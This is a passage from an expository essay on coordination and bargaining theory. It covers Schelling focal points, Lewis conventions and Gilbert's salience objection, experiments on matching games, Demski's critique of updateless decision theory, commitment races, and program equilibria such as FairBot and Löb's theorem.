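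His model sorts agents into types, each with its own values and opportunities. Let p(t′ | t) be the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent being of type t′, and let u_{t′,t}(a) be the value to type t of what an agent of type t′ achieves by doing a. With a very large number of agents, what any single agent does for itself hardly matters. If α is what the types do by default and β is the compromise, type t gains when

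Σ_{t′≠t} p(t′ | t) [u_{t′,t}(β_{t′}) − u_{t′,t}(α_{t′})] > p(t | t) [u_{t,t}(α_t) − u_{t,t}(β_t)].

The left side is the help that type t expects from the other types, and the right side is what it loses because agents of its own type now spend less on its values. An agent has to count the losses from all agents of its type, since its decision to compromise is evidence that the others compromise too.

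Treutlein works through cases with two types in equal positions. Suppose that the value of spending a share s of one's resources on a goal is √s, and that each agent thinks any other agent has the opposite values with probability p. If every agent spends a share s on the other type's goal, each type's expected value is proportional to

(1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s.

This is highest when s = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), and the symmetry of the case makes that the Nash solution. Compared with a default of spending everything on one's own goal, the results are:

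| Probability of opposite values | Share spent on the other goal | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As p falls, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to p squared. When agents think the other type is rarer, they expect help from fewer agents, and each of those agents gives less. Stuart Armstrong called this the "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, the gain shrinks more slowly.

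These agents can divide their resources, so they can reach a symmetric compromise without a coin. Dai's agents can choose only C or D, and any symmetric plan without a shared signal sometimes fails. A conflict over equilibria is easier to settle when each player can concede part of what they want.

Treutlein also generalises dependency equilibria to this setting, and proves that any compromise at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Agents can keep to the compromise if they believe that, if they abandoned it, the others would do so too and play the Nash equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium when the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not single it out, however, because the same is true of every other compromise that leaves nobody worse off than in that Nash equilibrium.

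The disagreement point is especially unclear here because no negotiations take place that could break down. The natural candidate is a Nash equilibrium, in which all players pursue only their own values. Another is the *threat point*, where each player picks the fallback action that most improves its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that bargaining from the threat point can leave a player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. The players' inability to deliver threats across disconnected regions may not rule out this option. They can't bargain across those regions either, and Treutlein suspects that if imagined bargaining can guide their choices, imagined threats might too.

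When there are many agents, some may form a smaller group. A compromise is in the *core* if no group can make all its members better off by leaving and making its own compromise. Treutlein finds that the Nash solution can fall outside the core with either disagreement point. Agents would then have to work out which group to cooperate with, as well as which outcome to aim for.

Whether a stable compromise exists depends on what a departing group expects the outsiders to do. Treutlein proves that the core, the set of stable compromises, is never empty if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others and the group expects the worst that the outsiders might do while still choosing efficiently for themselves. If the group instead expects them to play a Nash equilibrium, the core can be empty. Two agents who cooperate may harm a third, who then does worse than if nobody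 had cooperated. In such cases, no stable compromise leaves everyone at least as well off as in the Nash equilibrium. Treutlein regards this as a strong argument against using that equilibrium as the disagreement point, and proposes a different disagreement point that guarantees stability.

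## Focal points and conventions

Bargaining theory offers several reasonable rules for settling a conflict over equilibria, but the players still have to pick the same rule. People often coordinate without any theory. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students when and where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if they couldn't communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Two people could meet just as well at a bar or a library, but the terminal was a traditional meeting place. Game theorists call an option a focal point, or Schelling point, if players settle on it because it stands out for reasons other than its payoff.

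Schelling tried other puzzles on small groups. In one, players A and B won money only if both named the same side of a coin. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 in B's. In another, three players won only if they all wrote the letters A, B and C in the same order, and 33 of 40 people wrote ABC. He also asked people to claim part of $100, with the rule that they and a partner would get what they claimed only if the two claims came to no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Any two claims that add up to $100 form an equilibrium, so an even split can be a focal point for players whose interests conflict.

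Schelling's questions were informal, but focal points seem to have helped much more with the letters than with the coin. A randomly paired A and B would name the same side of the coin 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two independent coin tosses. Three respondents, one from each position, would all write ABC about 55% of the time, while three people who each wrote the letters in a random order would agree only once in 36 tries on average.

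A solution that ignores the names of the options, such as Harsanyi and Selten's, can't use focal points of this kind. Schelling thought that the use of labels "may depend more on imagination than on logic". *The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni, 2022) starts from this remark. If the payoffs don't favour an option, it isn't obvious why a rational player should choose it just because it stands out.

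### Precedent and convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave one answer in *Convention* (1969). Suppose a telephone call cuts off and both people want to resume it. They succeed only if one calls back while the other waits, so the game has the same structure as Dai's. They can use their roles as caller and receiver to choose different actions, as Dai's copies used their numbers. If the original caller has called back before, both people expect this to happen again, which gives the caller a reason to call and the receiver a reason to wait.

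Lewis treated precedent as one source of salience, the quality of standing out from the alternatives. An earlier solution stands out because it worked before. If people keep using it, it may become a convention. Lewis defines a convention as a regular way of handling a recurring coordination problem where everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

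A convention can form without an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces this idea to David Hume, whose example was two men in a rowing boat who keep time without promising to. According to the entry, in most theories that explain something by convention, there was an equally good alternative, and neither nature nor general rational considerations determined the choice. For example, people in the United States drive on the right, but driving on the left would have worked too.

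A convention gives people an ordinary reason to conform, because it is evidence of what others will do, but it gives them no reason to have adopted that convention instead of its reverse. Similarly, an agent that knows its copy breaks ties alphabetically has a reason to do the same, but no reason for both of them to use alphabetical order instead of reverse alphabetical order.

Precedents also need interpretation. Suppose a daughter has always been the one to telephone her father, and has always called back when the line failed. One day he telephones her, and the line fails. "The caller calls back" and "the daughter calls back" both fit every past case, but now they differ on who should call. To use the precedent, father and daughter must find the same pattern natural. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden treats salience as a basis for learning from past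 cases as well as a way to choose when there are none.

### Gilbert's objection

Precedent can't explain how strangers coordinate on a new problem. In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) asks whether salience alone gives a rational agent a reason to choose an option. In her example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. If they press the same colour, they go free, and otherwise they die. The kidnapper then plays them both a radio report about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, clothes and food are all red, his favourite colour. Red now stands out for both prisoners, and this is common knowledge between them.

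Suppose Sally and Joe reason perfectly, act on the balance of reasons and want to live, and that all this is common knowledge. Sally sees that she should press red if Joe will. To find out whether he will, she looks at the problem from his side and sees that he should press red if she will. Reproducing his reasoning therefore brings her back to the question of what she will do. Probabilities don't help, since nothing so far makes Joe more likely to press red than blue.

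Sally could rely on people's tendency to choose what stands out. Gilbert accepts that this would give Sally a reason, but one based on a belief about how people behave. Gilbert leaves such beliefs out of the example because she wants to know whether reason could produce the tendency. She concludes that it couldn't, and that when people choose a salient option for no further reason, they "act blindly."

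Another version of the story shows that an option can be salient without there being a reason to choose it. This time the radio announces that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red stands out even more than before, but only because neither of them will press it.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued that the players have good reason to choose the salient option because doing so is the only way to coordinate, or at least the easiest and most reliable. Gilbert replies that they would coordinate just as well if both pressed blue. She agrees that if anything can help Sally and Joe, it must be salience, since they have nothing else to go on, but it doesn't follow that salience does help. And if "most reliable" means that people usually choose what stands out, Heal is relying on the evidence about behaviour that she claimed not to need.

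### Redescribing the game

In 1975 the philosopher David Gauthier had proposed that players could change how they describe their options. Instead of comparing four colours, Sally and Joe can each compare pressing the colour that stands out with pressing one of the other three at random. If a match is worth 1, the expected payoffs are:

| | Salient colour | Another colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Salient colour** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
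| **Another colour** | 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

This is a version of the high/low game. Four equally good equilibria have become one that is best for both players and one that is worse. Players who follow a principle of aiming for the best equilibrium can now select red.

The redescribed game has the same problem as the high/low game, because Sally's best reply still depends on what she expects Joe to do. If Joe presses red with probability p, red is worth p to Sally and a random other colour is worth (1 − p)/3, so red is better only if p is above 1/4. If she thinks Joe is equally likely to press any of the four colours, p is 1/4 and she is indifferent. So redescribing the game makes red the best joint choice, but doesn't give a player who calculates best replies any new reason to choose it.

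Sally and Joe could also redescribe the game around blue and get the same table with blue in place of red. The radio broadcast makes the red version more natural, but each of them needs some reason to expect the other to use it. Gilbert answers Gauthier much as she answers Schelling, who pointed out that people would solve more coordination problems if everyone followed the maxim of choosing the uniquely salient solution. She agrees that this would be useful, but not that every rational agent must therefore follow the maxim.

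### Frames and labels

In Bacharach's variable frame theory, players can choose only among options they can describe, and what they can describe depends on what they notice, not on a deliberate redescription of the game. A player's frame is the set of features she uses to think about the options. Each feature has an availability, which is the probability that a player will notice it.

For example, two players have to choose the same one of ten blocks. Both notice that two are red and eight are blue. One of the blue blocks also has a faint scratch, which each player independently notices with probability v. A player who notices only colour has three plans. If both players pick any block at random, they match with probability 1/10. If both pick a random blue block, they match with probability 1/8. Picking a random red block is the best plan because red is the rarer colour, so two players who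 follow it match with probability 1/2.

A player who notices the scratch can also choose the scratched block, which is the only one of its kind. If everyone who notices it chooses it, she matches whenever her partner has noticed it too, which happens with probability v. If they all pick a random red block instead, she matches half the time. The scratched block is better for her when v is above 1/2, so a rare feature helps players coordinate only if it is easy enough to notice.

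The comparison changes if we make it before the players look at the blocks. When those who notice the scratch choose that block and the others pick red, the overall chance of a match is

v² + (1 − v)²/2.

This is more than 1/2 only if v is above 2/3. With v = 0.6, using the scratch raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% for a player who sees it, but lowers it from 50% to 20% for a player who misses it. The average falls to 44%. A UDT1.1 agent that treated noticing the scratch as an input would use the scratch only if v were above 2/3.

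Sugden's theory of labels, published in 1995, also allows players to see the same options under different labels. Each player considers rules for choosing by the labels she sees, and looks for the one that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) classes this as a form of team reasoning. Suppose two people have to name the same flower. "Name the first flower you think of" is a poor rule because people think of different flowers. "Name the flower that most people think of first" works much better, provided they agree on which one that is.

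Neither theory refutes Gilbert's argument about individual best replies. In both, the players compare joint plans or rules, which Gilbert doesn't count as part of game-theoretic rationality. The players can also face ties between rules. For example, "Name the flower that most people think of second" would work as well as the previous rule if everyone followed it and knew the answer.

Kets and colleagues still have each player choose her own best reply, but give her some evidence about the other player. In their model, each player first feels an impulse towards one option. She then works out her best reply to the impulse she expects the other player to have. She repeats this, each time replying to what the other would have done one step earlier, until neither wants to change. The impulses are correlated, because someone who finds an option salient can expect others to find it salient too.

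Suppose two players are trying to pull the same one of two equal levers. Both have an impulse to pull the left lever with probability 0.6, and both have an impulse to pull the right one with probability 0.2. Their impulses differ the rest of the time, and each player is drawn to the right while the other is drawn to the left with probability 0.1. A player drawn to the right should follow her impulse, because the probability that the other player is drawn there too is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. A player drawn to the left has even more reason to follow hers. If both follow their impulses, they match 80% of the time. They would match every time if both always pulled the left lever, but neither gains by doing this alone.

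Gilbert can accept this result, since she allows that salience may be a sufficient clue for agents with the right instincts or psychological tendencies. The players in this model use a known correlation between their impulses, which they didn't discover by reason alone.

### What people choose when they try to match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people who coordinate simply name whatever comes to mind. One group of 88 people answered a series of questions however they liked, while another group of 90 tried to give the same answers as an unknown partner. Geurts (2015) reproduces the leading answers to four of the questions. The last two columns below give the chance that two people from the same group would match on one of those leading answers.

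| Question | Top free answer | Top answer when matching | Match, free | Match, trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose, 35% | Rose, 67% | 16% | 47% |
| Any year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% | 2% | 39% |
| Any colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% | 27% | 42% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% | 3% | 21% |

People clearly did more than report what came to mind. If they had only tried to guess the most popular free answer, and had guessed correctly, they would have said blue and 7 instead of red and 1. Only 4.5% of people freely chose 1, but it is the smallest positive number, so people could find it with a simple rule. Some who chose red may have wrongly guessed that it was the more popular colour, so these results don't prove that everyone looked for a rule.

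People can miss a good rule even when they could easily apply it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid students at the University of California, San Diego $5 each if they and a partner chose the same name from a set of three. Each set contained two American presidents and one Chinese city. Other students got $5 each if they and a partner both picked the name that another participant had judged different from the rest.

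| Options | Chose the city to match | Chose the city as different |
|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% |

The students could easily tell that the city was the odd one out. But with famous presidents on the list, most of those trying to match didn't pick it, and they matched about as often as if they had chosen at random. A unique option isn't enough for people to coordinate if other options draw attention for different reasons.

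Focal points may also vary between populations. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe an experiment by Bardsley and colleagues in which Dutch participants tried to choose the same city from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Forty-four percent chose Mannheim, the only city that isn't a capital, although only 17% guessed that others would pick it when free to choose. English participants had a list in which Calais was the odd one out, and 61% chose Paris. However, the lists were different, so the contrast may not be due to nationality.

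### Small differences in payoffs

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested how focal points work when the players prefer different equilibria. They asked people in Chicago to imagine that they and a partner could each go to the Sears Tower or to the less famous AT&T Building across the street. When both would get $100 for meeting at either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. Two people choosing independently at these rates would meet 82% of the time.

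The next version of the game added a dollar to one of each player's payoffs. One player would get $101 for meeting at the Sears Tower and $100 for meeting at the AT&T Building, and the other would get the reverse. Only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower, so a pair could expect to meet no more than about 52% of the time.

The extra dollar hardly changes anyone's best reply. A player who prefers the AT&T Building should still go to the Sears Tower if the other player is more than 101/201 (about 50.2%) likely to go there. If people had still expected 90% of others to choose the Sears Tower, they should have chosen it too. The difference in payoffs evidently made them less confident that others would follow the label, or led them to think about something else.

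The money in the skyscraper game was imaginary, which weakens the result, but the web appendix to *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* also gives instructions for games with real payments. In one, two players were paid if they chose the same letter, X or Y. In the equal version, each got $5 for a match. In an unequal version, one got $5 and the other $6, and the letter they matched on determined who got more. Across its experiments, the paper reports frequent coordination with equal payoffs and widespread failure with unequal ones. The failures varied with the size of the payoff difference in ways that suggested players were reasoning a limited number of steps ahead, as in cognitive hierarchy theory.

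Larger sums don't seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes increased coordination on the salient label only when the players' payoffs were equal. When the payoffs were unequal, players coordinated about as often as the mixed Nash equilibrium predicts, whatever the stakes. Kets and colleagues doubt that their process of adjusting impulses will give players consistent expectations in a game like the Battle of the Sexes, at least without further assumptions about how people understand each other.

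A salient label may therefore not be enough for Dai's agents with payoffs of 4 and 5. They might still follow an established convention about who takes D, since each does best to conform if the other will. But the convention would have to be firm enough that each still expects the other to conform after noticing that the alternative outcome pays one of them more.

### Alphabetical order as a focal point

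The tie-breaking rule that completes Dai's solution is a focal point. A programmer who needs some fixed order is likely to think of the alphabet first, for much the same reason that people who have to pick the same number think of 1.

Exact copies share the rule whether or not it is salient, but agents with separately written programs need a reason to expect each other to use the same order. If a proportion r of the other agents would pick AB in Dai's game and the rest would pick BA, an agent that picks AB wins with probability r. It should pick AB if r is above 1/2, but it needs evidence about which option most of the others would pick.

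The rule "use alphabetical order" can also select different options, depending on what one alphabetizes. AB comes before BA if one compares the outputs on input 1 first, but BA comes first if one starts with input 2, where it returns A. In the presidents experiment, Buchanan comes first by surname, but Franklin Pierce comes first by given name. Two drivers who take the alphabetically first side of the road will crash if one thinks in English, where "left" comes before "right", and the other thinks in French, where *droite* (right) comes before *gauche* (left).

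People don't always use alphabetical order to coordinate, even when it gives a clear answer. Gneezy and Rottenstreich had their students shuffle name cards so that they couldn't coordinate on whichever name was listed first. The students could still have chosen alphabetically, since Abraham Lincoln comes first by both first and last name in the two sets with famous presidents. Only 33% and 37% chose him, which is close to chance.

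An agent may assume that another also uses alphabetical order if it can read the other's code, or if such agents have an established convention of using that order. It may also have good reason to assume this if both were built by people with similar training who describe the options in the same way. Without such evidence, Gilbert's argument applies to alphabetical order just as it does to red. An agent can't conclude that the other will use the order just because it is available and everyone would gain by using it.

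### Logical correlation or shared history?

When two people find the same option salient, their choices are correlated, but the correlation needn't be logical. Sally and Joe both think of red because they heard the same broadcast. If Sally pressed blue, the broadcast would still have happened and red would still stand out to Joe. The broadcast is a common cause of their impressions, and even a causal decision theorist can use it to predict Joe's choice. Sally notices her impulse towards red before she acts, so she can predict Joe's choice from that impulse without treating her own choice as evidence.

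If Sally and Joe were exact copies, the same computation would turn the broadcast into an impression for both of them, so it couldn't make red stand out to one and blue to the other. Human strangers have only roughly similar minds, so their agreement probably depends on both similar reasoning and similar experience. Either can differ while the other is the same. For example, copies that see the levers in different orders run the same program on inputs that don't correspond, while two people who sort the same list, one by surname and the other by given name, have the same input but use different procedures.

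In a coordination game, Sally wants to match Joe, so a reliable prediction that he will press red is enough, whatever its basis. In the prisoner's dilemma, the basis matters. If her only evidence that Joe will cooperate is their shared upbringing, an agent following functional decision theory would defect in her place. On that theory, her decision doesn't affect Joe's upbringing, just as the homeowner's payment doesn't affect whether she has termites.

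## Agents that are not copies of each other

The numbered copies in Dai's game can follow a joint plan because they were a single agent until Omega copied it, and each can rederive the plan by running the same program with the same prior. Agents with different origins have no shared starting point. In 2019 Abram Demski argued that updateless decision theory has no good way to coordinate such agents, and that the problem lies in the idea behind the theory as well as its details.

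### Choosing a policy without looking

Demski's post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, begins with a case in which updateless agents do well. In Chicken, a driver who learns that the other will go straight does best to swerve, which gets 1 instead of 0. An updateless agent can exploit this by choosing the policy "go straight whatever the other driver does", which gets it 3. Demski says the updateless agent decides "before" the other one, meaning that the other agent responds to its policy, not that it decides earlier in time.

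Two updateless agents can't each decide before the other. Demski compares them to people who write down their decisions simultaneously, without seeing each other's. Agents that follow other theories may also have to move at the same time, but they can use past experience to guess what the others will do. An updateless agent chooses its policy from its prior alone, although that policy can make its actions depend on evidence.

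UDT1.1 still works for copies because they all compare mappings by the same prior. Demski thinks it is reasonable to assume a common prior within one agent, but sees no good reason to assume one between agents. In practice, people have similar beliefs because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, so if they set aside what they have learned, they lose the source of their agreement. Demski raises the same problem for moral theories that ask people to choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. People that ignorant may not know how to construct the same veil.

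Timing is also a problem, because each agent wants to settle its policy first so that the other will respond to it. But to choose well, an agent needs to understand how the other will respond, which takes time. Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing a single action, and hurrying leaves less time for it. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

An agent could instead adopt the policy of thinking longer before committing. To see that this is wise, it would have to recognise early on how poor its early beliefs are. Logical induction, which Demski regards as the best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics, gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs formed after little computation.

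### Objections to the argument

One commenter thought updateless agents could discourage bullies. In Chicken, a driver might turn itself into one that never swerves because it foresees that the agent will then give way. If the agent would crash into such a driver instead, the driver has no reason to become one. The commenter proposed a program that looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I'll get at least this much" and takes the action with the best guarantee. This program swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will swerve.

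Another participant said they would go straight against this program, since it could work out their move and would then swerve. The commenter conceded that a person who trusts the program's proof system can beat it this way. The proposal therefore still leaves an advantage to the player who doesn't respond to the other.

cousin_it objected that no player can be best in games with several players, because which player does best depends on who else is playing. Another commenter gave a simple version of the argument. If a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on which opponent you face.

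Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone, but pointed out that a single agent in an unknown environment has the same limitation. That agent can still use decision theory to work out what is best given its uncertainty. He wanted an equally satisfying account of games, with no special reasoning that applies only to other agents. He thought Nash equilibrium doesn't provide one because it assumes that players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, even though a game may have several.

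One reply was that game theory applies however players reason, even to side-blotched lizards, whose three mating types don't reason about strategy, and so it limits what any decision theory can achieve. This reply explains why an agent can't escape a bad situation by reasoning alone, but it doesn't answer Demski's question of which equilibrium the agent should aim for.

### The race to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the same race among agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. When such an agent learns of another's commitment, it gives in if resisting would be worse for it. It can also benefit from making commitments that others will learn of. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

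Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents have both committed to punish bullying, but one defines it as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other as asking for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives. In the version of Dai's game in which player 1 can get 10, Nash's rule favours player 1 more than the other rule does. If player 1 asks for its share under Nash's rule and player 2 asks for its share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each asks for more than the other considers fair, so each punishes the other for bullying.

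Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might not wait even if they foresee this, because each gains by committing a little earlier than the others, though all would benefit if everyone learned more first. To the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, he replies that an artificial agent, unlike a person, could bind itself by changing its own code. He was not certain that the problem is big.

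*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid such races. It proposed that an agent could resist another's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still made the weaker claim that the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

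### Cooperation by proof

Agents that can read each other's source code have less to guess about each other. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and returns an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although others had studied such games since the 1980s.

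The simplest way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is to submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. But the programs must match exactly, so if one player adds a space to the code, both programs defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a less fragile program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

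Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it also proves P. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

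Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has three steps:

1. By the definition of FairBot, if B has a proof then A is true, and if A has a proof then B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

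Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument also applies to programs with different code. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different formal systems if these have enough in common.

This FairBot isn't quite a program, because it may have to search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate, if the limit is large enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues put results of this kind into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

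Quite different programs can cooperate too. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, compares four designs:

- FairBot.
- PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would probably defect against one that always defects. Unlike FairBot, it takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone.
- A program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's.
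- A program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

Oesterheld shows that every pairing of these designs leads to mutual cooperation if PrudentBot's standard for "probably" isn't too strict. The program that cooperates only with exact copies doesn't reach mutual cooperation with any of the four.

These programs can cooperate without a common origin because their designers aimed at the same outcome. Löb's theorem can equally lead to defection. A program could instead be written to defect if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise to cooperate. By the same three steps, two such programs prove that they will both defect, and they do.

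### FairBot in an imagined repeated game

Demski reads FairBot as playing a repeated game. One can calculate what proof-based programs do against each other by working through a series of imagined rounds. In each round, "there is a proof that X" counts as true if X was true in every earlier round. It always counts as true in the first round, because there are no earlier ones. In the real game, the programs do whatever they eventually settle on in the imagined rounds.

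FairBot therefore cooperates in the first imagined round and keeps cooperating until the other program defects, after which it always defects. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. Two FairBots never defect against each other. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates in the first imagined round and defects from then on, so it defects in the real game.

The same method shows what happens when proof-based programs play Dai's 4/5 game, in which the player that takes D gets 5 if the other takes C. Suppose the players can submit either of two programs:

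- *Take* plays D if it can prove that the other program plays C. Otherwise it plays C.
- *Give* plays C if it can prove that the other program plays D. Otherwise it plays D.

| Programs | Round 1 | Round 2 onwards | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take, Take | D, D | C, C | 0, 0 |
| Take, Give | D, C | D, C | 5, 4 |
| Give, Take | C, D | C, D | 4, 5 |
| Give, Give | C, C | D, D | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are those of the original game, with Take in place of D and Give in place of C. The players still have to choose differently, and each still wants to be the one that gets 5. Barasz and colleagues make the general point in their list of open problems that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining games, which leaves open how to resolve those.

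If the players can submit any program, the race to commit also returns. A program that always plays D gets 5 against either Take or Give, because both respond by playing C. If both players submit that program, they get nothing.

### Repetition and readable code add equilibria

In an earlier post, *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018), Demski suggests that imagined repetition is common. An agent can predict what will happen in a game by examining simpler versions of it, including the same game between players with less time to think. It can then treat these simpler games as a history and use strategies that depend on it, such as cooperating as long as the other player has cooperated. This makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once.

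But repetition also makes many other outcomes possible. Roughly, according to the *folk theorem* for repeated games, players who are patient enough can sustain any average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to. They do this by following a plan and punishing anyone who departs from it. The plan can be a bad one, and Demski notes that players can end up defecting nearly all the time even though much better equilibria exist.

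Tennenholtz proved a similar theorem for program games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it as follows. With suitable limits on the programs to make sure that they halt, a program equilibrium can produce payoffs v₁, …, vₙ if and only if they are

- *feasible*, meaning that the players can get them by some combination of independent strategies;
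- *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible.

In symbols, the second condition is

vᵢ ≥ min over s₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where s₋ᵢ is a combination of independent strategies for the other players and aᵢ is player i's action.

In the 4/5 game, player 2 can hold player 1's expected payoff to 20/9, or about 2.22, by taking D with probability 5/9, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. With any other probability, either C or D would give player 1 more than 20/9. Player 1 can guarantee 20/9 by taking D with probability 4/9. The same is true with the players reversed, so a program equilibrium can give the players any feasible payoffs of at least 20/9 each.

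| Player 1 takes D | Player 2 takes D | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 5 | 4 |
| Never | Always | 4 | 5 |
| 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 4.09 | 3.29 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The last row is the best common mixed strategy, which isn't an equilibrium of the original game. It becomes stable if the players' programs can read each other's code and both players submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, take D with probability 1/2. Otherwise, take D with probability 5/9." A player who submits anything else gets at most 2.22, compared with 2.25 when both submit this program. Both players would be much better off in either of the first two rows, but neither can get there by changing only their own program.

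This version of the theorem doesn't cover the fair public coin, which gives each player an expected payoff of 4.5. When the players randomise independently, the difference between their expected payoffs equals the difference between their probabilities of taking D. Equal payoffs therefore require equal probabilities, and each player's expected payoff is then at most 2.25.

Cooper and colleagues prove a second version for programs that also receive a shared sequence of random numbers. In this version, any payoffs that the players can reach with correlated actions are possible in equilibrium, provided that each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff. These now include the best equal outcome, which the players reach by using a fair coin to assign the roles. They also include payoffs of 4.9 and 4.1, from a coin that gives player 1 the better role 90% of the time, so shared randomness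 makes the best equal outcome possible but doesn't single it out.

Their programs simulate the imagined repetition. Each program reads the shared sequence until it reaches a number below some small ε, and it simulates as many earlier rounds as there were numbers before that one. It runs all the programs for those rounds and responds to the resulting history. A program in a simulated round has no information that later rounds exist, so it has to act as if its choice might be the real one.

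Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who each get 10 gold pieces if they all cooperate. One pirate's program can use its private random numbers to defect three-quarters of the time, making the same choice in every simulated round as in the real game. The other two detect the defection only when it happens, and they can't correlate their punishments with the choice they failed to detect. The defector averages more than 10 gold pieces, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium for programs of this kind.

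Letting players read each other's code also preserves the original game's pure equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues show that players can turn any pure Nash equilibrium into a program equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore their input. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by being the only one to switch to FairBot.

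### Learning which equilibrium to expect

Demski concludes that agents generally have to learn which equilibrium they are in. Real experience can supply the common expectations that a prior doesn't. If both players have seen most others give way to player 1 in the 4/5 game, they have a reason to expect it again, and they are then following a convention.

Simulated experience is less reliable as a guide, because agents may simulate different histories. A commenter on Demski's 2018 post asked when agents would have a reason to imagine compatible repetitions of a game. Demski's account doesn't ensure that they will. Agents that run Taylor's practice rounds separately have the same problem when two outcomes tie for best.

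An agent that knows the other is learning may act to influence what the other learns. In Chicken, it could go straight repeatedly to see whether the other learns to swerve. Another commenter suggested preventing this by having the agents play repeatedly without remembering earlier games, adjusting only their estimates of how likely each move is. Demski replied that an agent with no memory can't learn, and that if it retains enough to learn from, then under some learning methods it will use that information strategically and do better.

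Demski tentatively proposes a way to combine learning with updateless choice. Agents could remain updateless about facts in the world but learn from mathematics and from simulated play. They might then construct their veils of ignorance carefully enough that the veils match. He is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently, and says it is unclear whether the proposal would help several agents coordinate.

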